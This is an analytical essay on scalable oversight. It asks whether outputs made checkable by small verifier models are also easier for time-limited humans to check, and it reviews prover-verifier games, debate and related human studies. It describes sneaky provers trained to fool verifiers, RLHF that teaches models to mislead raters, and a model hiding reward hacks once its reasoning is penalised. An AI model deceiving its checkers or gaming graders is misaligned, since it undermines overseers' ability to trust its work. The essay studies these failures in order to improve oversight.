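# Do gains measured on small proxy evaluators transfer to human evaluators?

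## What would it mean for a gain to transfer from a small model to a person?

Language models learn much of their behaviour from judgments of their outputs. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or grade a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. A rater with three minutes to check a long program often can't, and judging gets harder as models take on work that few people could do themselves. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

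Some proposals change what the overseer reads. For example, a strong model might learn to write solutions that are easier to check, or two models might argue in front of a judge. Testing whether such a change helps requires judging the outputs before and after it, and very often a smaller language model does the judging. Such a model is a proxy evaluator, meaning a small or weak model whose judgments stand in for a person's.

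Two experiments from 2024 matter most here because they tested people as well as models. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a strong model to write grade-school maths solutions that a small model could check. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had strong models argue over reading-comprehension questions. Both used GPT-4-era models, which are now well out of date. Later work has only sometimes included people. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) builds on the maths experiment but leaves human evaluation to future work. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both people and models as judges, using newer models, and the results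 for the two differed, as the title suggests.

### Why use small models at all?

Researchers use models in place of human evaluators mostly because people are slow and expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist's labels, on tasks that can take several hours each. In *FLOWSTEP* (2026), a study of automated software workflows, model judges scored all 350 samples for between $0.07 and $1.41, depending on the model, while several of the researchers did the human annotation themselves. Khan and colleagues needed more than a thousand hours of annotator time for their human judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only model judges and made about five million model calls across nine tasks.

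Kirchner and colleagues give three reasons for using small "verifiers", their word for the model that does the checking:

- Developers already use models to help judge model outputs, and this scales further than relying on people alone.
- An experimenter can vary the capability gap between writer and checker, measured in the computation spent on pretraining, and see how legibility depends on it.
- Where human feedback on advanced systems is limited, making outputs checkable by less capable models may incrementally help people too.

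One advantage of using models as evaluators is that researchers can vary the gap in ability between the evaluator and the model it evaluates. They can pick evaluators with a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of that model's ability, which they couldn't do by recruiting people. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) puts the gap in its maths experiment at roughly a thousandfold. Kenton and colleagues used judges ranging from a 7-billion-parameter model up to the same model that did the debating. If people do end up as the weaker party, experiments like these are a way to study that situation in advance.

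Cost and control are good reasons to use small models as evaluators, whether or not they resemble people. But the hope that outputs a weak model can check will also be clearer to people depends on gains transferring, which is the question here. One reason to doubt that they do is that a person in a hurry and a model with a thousandth of the writer's compute may have different weaknesses, even though both are weaker than the writer. The model may get arithmetic wrong that the person can do at a glance, while the person may lose track of a long text that the model can take in whole.

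### Legibility, debate and consultancy

Legibility is how well a reader can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, including incorrect ones written to look right. A fluent solution with a hidden error is readable, but it isn't legible if readers accept it as correct. Legibility depends on the reader as well as the text, so the same solution can be legible to a small model but not to a person, or the reverse. Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility to humans by how accurately people judged solutions under a time limit, and acknowledge that this is one of many possible measures.

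In debate, two models argue for opposing answers over a fixed number of rounds, and a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, assuming that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a lie in a debate.

In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while a judge questions it and then decides whether to believe it. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Experimenters usually assign the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues describe this as simulating a worst case of RLHF, where human raters can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

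### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Calling a small model a good stand-in for people could mean that the two have similar accuracy, that they rank outputs similarly, or that a change that helps one also helps the other. Only the last is transfer, and neither of the others implies it.

Similar accuracy is the least informative kind of similarity between a model and a person. Both can get 75% of verdicts right and miss entirely different errors, so a rewrite that fixes the model's difficulties may do nothing for the person. Transfer also doesn't require similar accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges answered 48% of questions correctly with no help and 76% with debate, while people went from 60% to 88%. Both groups gained 28 points, although people were 12 points more accurate in each condition.

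When researchers validate a model judge, they usually report how closely its rankings agree with people's. *FLOWSTEP*, for instance, found agreement of 0.70 between its best model judge and the human labels, against 0.82 between humans, where 1 would be perfect. Such a figure describes a fixed pool of outputs, and optimisation changes the pool. In ordinary text, being correct and looking correct mostly go together, so an evaluator that responds only to looks can agree with people quite well. Once training rewards looking correct, outputs can improve in looks without becoming more correct, and the old agreement figure is no longer very informative.

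In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, for example, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a substitute for human raters on a programming task. It approved any program that passed the two simplest unit tests. The substitute wasn't a language model, but it served the same purpose as one. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two humans. They then trained a coding model to satisfy it. People who judged the trained model's programs got 45.7% of their verdicts wrong, up from 31.3% for programs the model wrote before training.

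Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined this paper's training code and argued, in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that bugs probably inflated the results. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the model's programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. When they fixed one of the paper's question-answering setups, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72% and the apparent cheating disappeared. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The paper is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence that near-human agreement with human raters, measured before optimisation, does not guarantee what happens during it.

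Medicine has faced the same problem for decades. Trials often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, because the outcome that matters, such as death, takes years to observe. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for such trials, calls for evidence that the surrogate is strongly associated with the outcome, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate tracks its effect on the outcome. The first corresponds to the small model and the person ranking alike, and the second to transfer. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a case where only the first held. Patients with irregular heart rhythms were more likely to die of heart disease, and regulators approved a new drug because it reduced these rhythms. Follow-up trials linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

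### Putting a number on transfer

Suppose researchers change a strong model's outputs so that a small model can judge them better. The proxy gain is the improvement in the small model's accuracy. The human gain is the improvement in people's accuracy on the same change of outputs. Transfer occurs when a proxy gain comes with a human gain in the same direction, and its size is a ratio:

transfer = human gain ÷ proxy gain

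In an invented example, the small model's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, a proxy gain of 20 points. People's accuracy on the same outputs rises from 75% to 85%, a human gain of 10 points. The ratio of human gain to proxy gain is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, so half the gain transfers. If people's accuracy had instead fallen from 75% to 70%, the ratio would be −0.25, because the change would have raised the model's accuracy but lowered people's.

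The ratio is useful but easy to overinterpret. People in the example started at 75% and had 25 points left to gain, while the model had 40. The model's error rate fell by half (from 40% to 20%) and people's fell by two fifths (from 25% to 15%), so the transfer ratio is 0.8 when measured by the relative drop in errors. The ratio is also unstable when the proxy gain is small, because dividing by two or three points magnifies any noise in the human result.

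The transfer ratio also depends on the starting point. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model and human judges gained equally from debate compared with no help, so the ratio of human to model gain was 1. With consultancy, the same model judges scored 54% and the people 78%. Moving from consultancy to debate therefore gave the models 22 points and the people only 10, a ratio of about 0.45. A transfer ratio means little without the four accuracies used to calculate it and the two conditions being compared.

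### Why correct and incorrect outputs need separate scores

A single accuracy figure can hide a change in how readers judge solutions. Suppose people see equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and accept 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones. They judge 90% of the correct solutions and 60% of the incorrect ones accurately, so they score 75%. After the strong model gets more training, people accept 98% of the correct solutions and 50% of the incorrect ones. Their score is now (98 + 50) ÷ 2 = 74%, almost the same as before, even though the solutions have become more convincing and no easier to check.

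The same judgments would have looked like a success if scored in other ways. Overall approval rose from 65% to 74%, and a study that showed people only correct solutions would have found an eight-point gain. A study that used the model's outputs as they came would have found nearly as large a gain if the model was usually right. With nine correct solutions for every incorrect one, people's accuracy rises from 87% to 93%, because the additional incorrect solutions they accept are a small share of the sample. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where human approval rose by 14.3 points while correctness barely changed, and people's acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

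Psychologists, however, often separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. They measure that ability with d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each acceptance rate to a position on the bell curve and takes the difference. In the invented example, d′ rises from about 1.53 to 2.05, which suggests that people have become better at discriminating but too lenient. With a stricter threshold they could reach about 85% accuracy, up from a previous best of about 78%. This assumes that the convincingness of correct and incorrect solutions follows bell curves of equal spread, and d′ is sensitive to small changes in a rate as high as 98%. Anyone relying on the verdicts people actually give still gets 74% accuracy. But the disagreement between accuracy and d′ is a good reason to publish both acceptance rates, from which a reader can compute either measure.

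The same goes for the proxy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats a model judge's rate of accepting good outputs separately from its rate of accepting bad ones, and warns that evaluations can be biased if they take the judge's verdicts as truth.

### What a time limit does to a human evaluator

Nearly all the human results in this area come from people working under constraints, often a time limit. Kirchner and colleagues gave their raters 45 seconds per solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. They told raters in the instructions that they might not have time to read everything and that this was "by design". Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program.

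One reason for a time limit is to leave room for improvement. Given ten minutes and a pencil, most adults would find the error in a grade-school maths solution however it was written, so a study would show no gain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made this argument for images in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed each picture for about 63 milliseconds so that people would make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures and small effects would show up in accuracy. A time limit also imitates the situation that worries researchers, in which the overseer can't check everything.

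Experiments disagree about what time pressure does besides lowering accuracy. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, gave people six seconds to judge news headlines. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%, but people became no more inclined to call a headline true. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, limited reading time to seven seconds but not the time to answer. People rated false news as more accurate under the limit, while their ratings of true news did not change significantly. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, limits of two and four seconds biased people toward saying that two photographs showed the same person, but limits of six and eight seconds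 did not. None of these tasks is much like checking a maths solution, but they suggest that a deadline can change which errors people miss, as well as how many.

A study that sets a tight time limit could find more transfer than the same people would show with an hour. Elsayed and colleagues showed images only briefly, partly because scientists believe brief exposures make human vision work more like the artificial networks under study, by leaving the brain less time to reprocess the image. If something similar holds for text, a tight limit makes people more like the proxy.

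## How is a strong model trained to write for a small verifier?

A model trained only to get the right answer can write solutions that are very hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model on grade-school maths problems, used a program to check its final answers, and rewarded it for correct ones regardless of how readable the working was. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, often working through a question in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

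A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Training rewards the prover more for solutions that the verifier scores highly. Because the easiest way to get a high score from a weak verifier may be to exploit its mistakes, the same prover is also trained to write wrong solutions that fool the verifier, and later verifiers learn from those attempts. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed this arrangement, the prover-verifier game, in 2021 and tried it in toy settings. Kirchner and colleagues applied it to language models that write out full solutions.

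### Completeness and soundness

The game is designed to meet two conditions from the theory of interactive proofs. This branch of computer science studies how a limited checker can verify the claims of a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

- Completeness: the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model class could write.

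Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for solution z to problem x, and let c(x, z) be 1 if the solution's answer is correct and 0 if not. Completeness requires that the helpful prover h satisfy c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every problem x. Soundness requires that for every prover s in the class and every problem x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Soundness alone is trivial to achieve, because a verifier can reject everything. Achieving both soundness and completeness is hard, because soundness covers provers that nobody has trained yet. Kirchner and colleagues limit soundness to provers of the same class as the helpful one because, they argue, a developer needs to know whether to trust a model of a certain size and training, rather than any conceivable adversary. No neural network will meet either condition exactly, so in practice they look for a prover that is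 usually right and a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones, at least when the wrong ones come from a limited amount of optimisation. A study of human readers needs to report the same two rates, for accepting correct solutions and for accepting wrong ones.

### One round of training

The prover and verifier train on grade-school word problems with known answers. These come from GSM, a standard dataset, and from 100,000 similar problems that the researchers generated with ChatGPT. The problems are split at random into separate halves, one for each model. Both models are from the GPT-4 family and were first lightly tuned on mathematical text, including human-written proofs. In the main run, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

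Training runs in rounds, each with two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In round 0 the solutions come from the prover as it was before any of this training. In later rounds they come from a mixture of that original prover and the provers from all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, which no longer changes. Each time it receives a problem, it also receives a role at random, helpful or sneaky, through its instructions.

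The sneaky instructions call for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, under the pretext that this will help a student. They include a warning of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

Both models restart from their initial weights each round, so a later verifier has had no more training than an earlier one and differs only in whose solutions it learned from. This makes the rounds easier to compare, since any improvement in the verifier must come from harder or more varied examples.

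The verifier learns by comparing solutions. Its score V(x, z) can be any number, and for a correct solution z₊ and an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem, training minimises

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) + λV²

averaged over many pairs and solutions. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the correct solution scores 2 and the incorrect one 1, the first term is about 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 1.31, so training pushes the correct solution's score up relative to the other. (The paper prints this term without its minus sign, which would train the verifier to rank solutions backwards.) The λV² term keeps scores near zero. Without it, the verifier could add any constant to all its scores for a problem and the loss would stay the same.

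A verifier trained this way ranks solutions to the same problem, whereas the human raters had to judge each solution correct or incorrect. The verifier's results are therefore mostly rankings, which are awkward to compare with human accuracy. The choice of loss probably matters little for the prover, because Kirchner and colleagues found in early experiments that a standard loss on single solutions led to similar training behaviour.

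Both phases of training need known answers, which is a more serious restriction because the tasks where overseers most need help often have none. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write legibly on labelled problems will also do so on unlabelled ones, but they trained on a single, fairly easy dataset and did not test this.

### The reward that worked best

The researchers tried three rewards for the prover, and Signed Relative Convincingness worked best. The prover writes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The verifier scores them, and the training code subtracts the batch average from each score to get a relative score. If a solution scores above average, its reward is its relative score when its correctness suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and the negative of that score when it doesn't. All other solutions get a reward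 of −1, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose a batch has four solutions, with scores of 2.0, 2.0, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 1.2, and the rewards are as follows.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect | 2.0 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
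| Incorrect | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |

Oddly, a helpful prover is penalized more for a correct solution with a low score (−1) than for an incorrect one that scores well (−0.8). Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritized convincing the verifier over playing the assigned role. A helpful prover can't earn a good reward from correct answers alone. It can't safely rely on convincing wrong ones either, because a wrong solution that scores 1.5 above average is penalized by 1.5.

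The researchers also tried a more obvious reward, which they call Correctness-Gated Convincingness. It gives the prover the verifier's score when the solution's correctness matches the prover's role, and a fixed penalty of −2 otherwise. Under this reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but only slowly learned to be convincing, and the verifier became easier to fool between rounds 1 and 3. The researchers suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths. They also say they may not have tuned this version well, so the comparison between the two rewards is only suggestive.

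The remaining variant dropped the roles and rewarded the prover with the verifier's score for any solution, correct or not. This is close to ordinary RLHF with a learned judge. In each round, the prover trained until its accuracy fell below 20%, when it was mostly writing high-scoring nonsense or errors. The next verifier trained on a balanced sample of its solutions. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, but their resistance to attacks using the other two rewards only sometimes improved.

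### What the theorem proves

Kirchner and colleagues support the design with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. The verifier moves first and commits to a way of scoring, knowing that the prover will respond as well as it can in each role. The game is at a Stackelberg equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing its strategy. By Theorem 1, if a prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, such an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

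If the verifier is complete and sound, the helpful prover already gets the highest possible reward, the sneaky prover can't get any wrong solution accepted, and the verifier makes no errors, so no player can gain by changing strategy. Conversely, suppose the game is at equilibrium and the verifier makes no errors on the solutions it receives, but would give some unseen wrong solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover could then get a higher reward by switching to that solution, which contradicts equilibrium, so no such solution exists.

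Several assumptions behind this fail in practice:

- Language models produce solutions at random, and a given model class can express only some of the possible mappings. A wrong solution that would fool the verifier may exist without the sneaky prover ever finding it.
- The proof takes it that the verifier's error reaches zero at equilibrium, so some verifier must be able to judge perfectly. A model with a thousandth of the prover's compute may not be able to.
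- Alternating between two neural networks comes with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, let alone quickly.
- The theorem requires every solution that suits the role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. The best-performing reward breaks this rule, as the −1 and −0.8 in the table show.

The theorem is a good reason to include a sneaky role, because without one nothing pushes the verifier towards soundness. It doesn't guarantee that any trained verifier is sound. It also applies to one verifier at a time, so even a perfect equilibrium with a small model wouldn't show whether a person could check the same text.

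### What the small verifier gained

In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions eventually scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. But as the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find convincing errors, and in later rounds it struggled to find them. This is the basic evidence that the verifier became more robust, but the two provers are one model with shared weights, so training in one role could have slowed learning in the other.

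To rule this out, the researchers trained new provers in the sneaky role only and set them against the verifiers from five rounds, using each of the three rewards as a separate attack. These provers also needed more steps to fool later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on any verifier after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. This is decent evidence that the verifiers resist one style of attack, reinforcement learning from the verifier's scores. The researchers didn't try attacks that use the verifier's internal weights, and they describe their tests as far from complete.

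The wrong solutions that got through also changed, increasingly consisting of sound work with one local mistake. In one example from round 0, a student takes three exams in three hours. The sneaky solution converts three hours to 150 minutes, adds 45 and 90 to get 110, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. By round 3, a sneaky solution about painting an apartment correctly adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, but then divides by 400 to get 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875. Rounding up gives four gallons of paint instead of three, and the remaining steps follow from that number. When GPT-4 graded small portions of sneaky solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds, while the worst portion stayed clearly flawed.

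Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifier with best-of-n selection, in which a prover writes n solutions to a problem and the one the verifier ranks highest becomes the answer. Any verifier does well on this test if the prover is usually right, so they used sets in which exactly half the solutions were correct. The verifier's top-ranked solution was correct more often in later rounds.

The verifier was better trained in each later round, and it chose among solutions from that round's helpful prover, so this improvement could come from the verifier's training, the change in the text, or both. Only the change in the text could help a person, since nobody retrains the person between rounds. If the whole improvement came from the verifier's training, there would be nothing to transfer. A cleaner measure would have one fixed verifier judge solutions from the first and last provers. Neither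 the attacks nor the best-of-n test does this, so they don't supply a proxy gain to divide the human gain by.

### How small should the verifier be?

The training behaved similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Outside that range, it went wrong in different ways.

When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. In one problem from this run, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya, so he is 45. The prover's solution began with many sentences about defining useful concepts and introducing useful notations, then switched to dollars and ended with the father paying $385. A verifier this weak may be unable to check anything, in which case training would not reward the prover for sound reasoning.

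When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was good at maths but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model very similar to itself, so the prover in the sneaky role keeps finding new ones. A strong verifier may also put less pressure on the prover to write simply, because it can follow convoluted working, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

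Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the pretraining compute, and they say bad settings could explain the failures at the extremes. If the pattern is real, choosing a small verifier isn't enough, because it has to be weak enough to need clear writing and strong enough to reward it. A hurried person also can't be placed on a scale of pretraining compute, so nobody can say in advance which verifier size would best stand in for one.

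### The legibility tax and a possible way around it

Training the prover to write legibly lowered its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports that the prover trained with the game solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They note that the gap narrowed in later rounds and that their measurement may overstate the loss, because the model did much of its reasoning in the same text that had to convince the small verifier.

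They also worry that putting pressure on the reasoning itself could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking (gaming the grader) became 61% less common, while the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

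Kirchner and colleagues suggested dividing the work so that one model reasons without constraint and another makes the result readable. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver purely for correctness, then stop training it. A translator receives the problem and the solver's finished solution, and rewrites the solution for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it also receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a wrong one.

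This requires different definitions. Kirchner and colleagues define completeness so that the prover must be right every time, and a model fails it by making even one easily caught mistake. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept a translation whenever its answer is correct. They prove a matching theorem that the equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. Their reward adjusts the earlier one for the solver's errors. A faithful translation with an above-average score is rewarded by its relative score if the solver was right and penalized by the same amount if the solver was wrong, which discourages the translator from making mistakes persuasive.

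On 1,024 test problems, the trained solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions were 56.9% correct, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee's version of the original single-prover game reached only 22.3%. That figure probably exaggerates the translator's advantage, because their version differs from the original in its models, learning algorithm and several other details, and they stopped it after four rounds. They also note that the single prover may have lost accuracy because it had to write its proof without first reasoning in private. If so, letting it reason first might recover much of the lost accuracy without a translator.

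The preserved accuracy is also less impressive than it may look, because the translator sees the solver's answer and only has to repeat it, which it did 99.8% of the time. A translation counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if its solution steps differ. There is only limited evidence that the translations became more legible. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. The difference in model size was also modest, with a 7-billion-parameter translator writing for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Kim and Lee saw little improvement in legibility in a preliminary run with a half-billion-parameter verifier.

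One of their printed examples gives some reason for doubt. The problem asks for the total number of books a library lends if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the faithful translation works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps, in nearly identical text, but gives the answer as 126. To tell which is right, a reader has to notice what the question asked and do the missing sum. The sum is easy here, but the training has removed the step that a person would most want to see. Kim and Lee leave tests with people to future work.

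## Did people also get better at checking those solutions?

People got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, but by the last round they judged them only about as accurately as solutions from the model before this training. For people, the main benefit was avoiding a large loss of accuracy. OpenAI reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers.

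Kirchner and colleagues tested people in a small pilot and then in a much larger main campaign. In a single sentence of their abstract, they report that human accuracy rose on the helpful prover's solutions and fell on the sneaky prover's. Only the rise comes from the main campaign; the fall comes from the pilot, which they call "potentially flawed".

### The main campaign and the pilot

In the main campaign, 75 contractors judged solutions to problems from the maths dataset's test set. The solutions came from the starting model, the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each problem, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution from each model where possible. They dropped problems that yielded only correct or only incorrect solutions in 128 attempts, about a third of the problems per round.

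The researchers assigned solutions to contractors at random, making sure each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect ones from every version of the model. Someone who guessed would therefore score about 50%. Contractors had 45 seconds per solution and worked for at most four hours in total, to limit practice and tiredness. They never learned whether their verdicts were right. The researchers excluded four people whose results were indistinguishable from chance, and collected 15,983 judgments, or more than 200 per person.

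One sample task is to find the total weight of a container holding a frog, a beetle, a toad, a snake and a bird, given how their weights compare. The solution reaches the correct answer, 260 pounds, through about 200 words of working and then a long chain of sums, with remarks along the way that "the pink frog is a green toad". Contractors had instructions to be lenient about language and to guess from what they had read if they ran out of time.

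The pilot had only 10 contractors, who had one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order, starting with round 0, over about a month. Any difference between rounds could therefore come from the solutions or from changes in the contractors.

| Solutions that people judged | Result | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, compared with the starting model | Accuracy fell | Main |
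| Helpful prover, later rounds compared with earlier ones | Accuracy rose | Main |
| Final helpful prover, compared with the starting model | About equal | Main |
| Sneaky prover, later rounds compared with earlier ones | Accuracy fell | Pilot |
| Prover trained only for the verifier's approval, over three rounds | No significant change | Pilot |
| Helpful prover trained against a verifier of its own size | Poor legibility | Pilot |

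### What training for correctness alone did to readers

Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate on the correctness-only model's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't state them in the text, so any figures are approximate. The human-accuracy axis on their main plot runs from 65% to 85%. If errors nearly doubled within that range, contractors were right roughly 80–85% of the time on the starting model's solutions and 65–73% on the correctness-only model's.

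The drop was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. This makes the drop more serious than the average suggests, because a checker adds little on problems the model almost always gets right.

Still, the test may overstate how hard the solutions were to understand. Contractors were told to judge the whole solution, but Kirchner and colleagues define a correct solution as one with the right final answer. A contractor who rejected a solution for its garbled working would therefore presumably have been marked wrong if the final answer was right. This would have happened most often with the correctness-only model, because its working was the most garbled.

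People with only 45 seconds may also not have reached the end of the correctness-only model's long solutions, and might have done much better with five minutes. Shorter solutions would help if people ran out of time but not if the working made no sense, and the campaign doesn't show how much of the loss came from each problem.

Newer experiments suggest that this loss is not limited to GPT-4-era models, although they used only models as readers. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained copies of three small models on the same kind of grade-school maths, some by reinforcement learning for correct answers and others to imitate written solutions. Three other small models then read part of each solution, without seeing the problem, and guessed the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the readers guessed worse when the solutions came from the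 copies trained by reinforcement learning, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had given an answer. Sullivan and Koller argue that a model's language drifts when the model has to discover new ways of reasoning, and much less when training only brings out what it can already do. Their evidence is weak because it comes from only three models. But if Sullivan and Koller are right, training only for correctness would damage legibility more on hard problems than on the easy ones that the contractors judged.

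### The helpful prover regained what early training lost

Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and reached correct verdicts faster. Kirchner and colleagues report that by the end the helpful prover matched the starting model's legibility. If people's accuracy rose to its level on the starting model, it must have been lower in the early rounds, so those rounds apparently made solutions harder for people to check and later rounds reversed that effect.

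People's accuracy at checking the solutions therefore rose from the early rounds but ended about where it was with the starting model. The prover's own accuracy did improve over the starting model, by about half as much as it did under correctness-only training, according to OpenAI. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives final accuracies of about 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training, which would put the starting model near 40%. On those figures, the game let the model solve about 20 percentage points more of the problems without making its solutions harder to check. That is a useful result, but it does not show that text written for a small model is clearer to people than ordinary text.

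OpenAI's printed examples show how the writing changed. In the problem where Shawna is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya, the starting model computes Shawna's age as 3², which gives the right answer only because Aliya is three. It then multiplies by five to get her father's age and stops. By round 5, the prover restates each fact from the problem before using it, and writes Shawna's age as 3 × 3. The later solution is more careful and easier to compare with the question, but also longer, which matters to someone with 45 seconds to check it. This might be part of why people's accuracy ended up no higher than at the start, though one example isn't enough to tell.

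The largest human gain comes from comparing the final helpful prover with the correctness-only model, but these models differ in ability as well as in how they write. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, and say they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point. A fairer comparison would use the correctness-only checkpoint that solved about as many problems as the helpful prover. If that checkpoint's solutions were still readable, stopping early would have achieved much of the same result without a verifier. The paper doesn't describe either tested checkpoint as matched in this way.

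I think the rise between rounds is the experiment's best evidence of transfer. The rounds differed only in the verifier's training data. As the verifiers became harder to fool, the provers trained against them wrote solutions that people judged more accurately. Random assignment also rules out the timing problem that affects the pilot.

The choice of problems probably didn't cause this rise either. A more accurate prover gets the easy problems right every time, and the researchers dropped problems that had no incorrect solutions. If they applied this rule to each round separately, contractors would have seen harder problems in later rounds, which should have lowered their accuracy. The same rule could exaggerate the harm from correctness-only training, since the model trained that way was the most accurate.

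All the solutions came from a single training run, which limits what the rise shows. Nearly 16,000 judgments give a good estimate of how well people could check these particular provers' solutions, but not of how much the result would vary if someone ran the training again. This variation may matter, because when Sullivan and Koller repeated correctness-only training with different random seeds, the Llama and Gemma copies drifted in different directions, so copies of the same model had trouble following each other's reasoning.

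The results also combine correct and incorrect solutions into one average, so they don't show whether people accepted more of the correct solutions, rejected more of the incorrect ones, or both.

### Did sneaky solutions fool people more?

The incorrect solutions in the main campaign were mistakes by models that had not been told to mislead. Only the pilot used incorrect solutions written to look right. Its contractors correctly labelled a "comparatively high" share of the sneaky prover's solutions, but that share fell over the rounds.

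Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the pilot. If contractors learned to spot typical tricks over the month, they would have done better on later rounds, and the true decline would be steeper than the measured one. Fatigue or boredom would have made them do worse on later rounds, and could have produced the whole decline even if the solutions had stayed equally easy to check.

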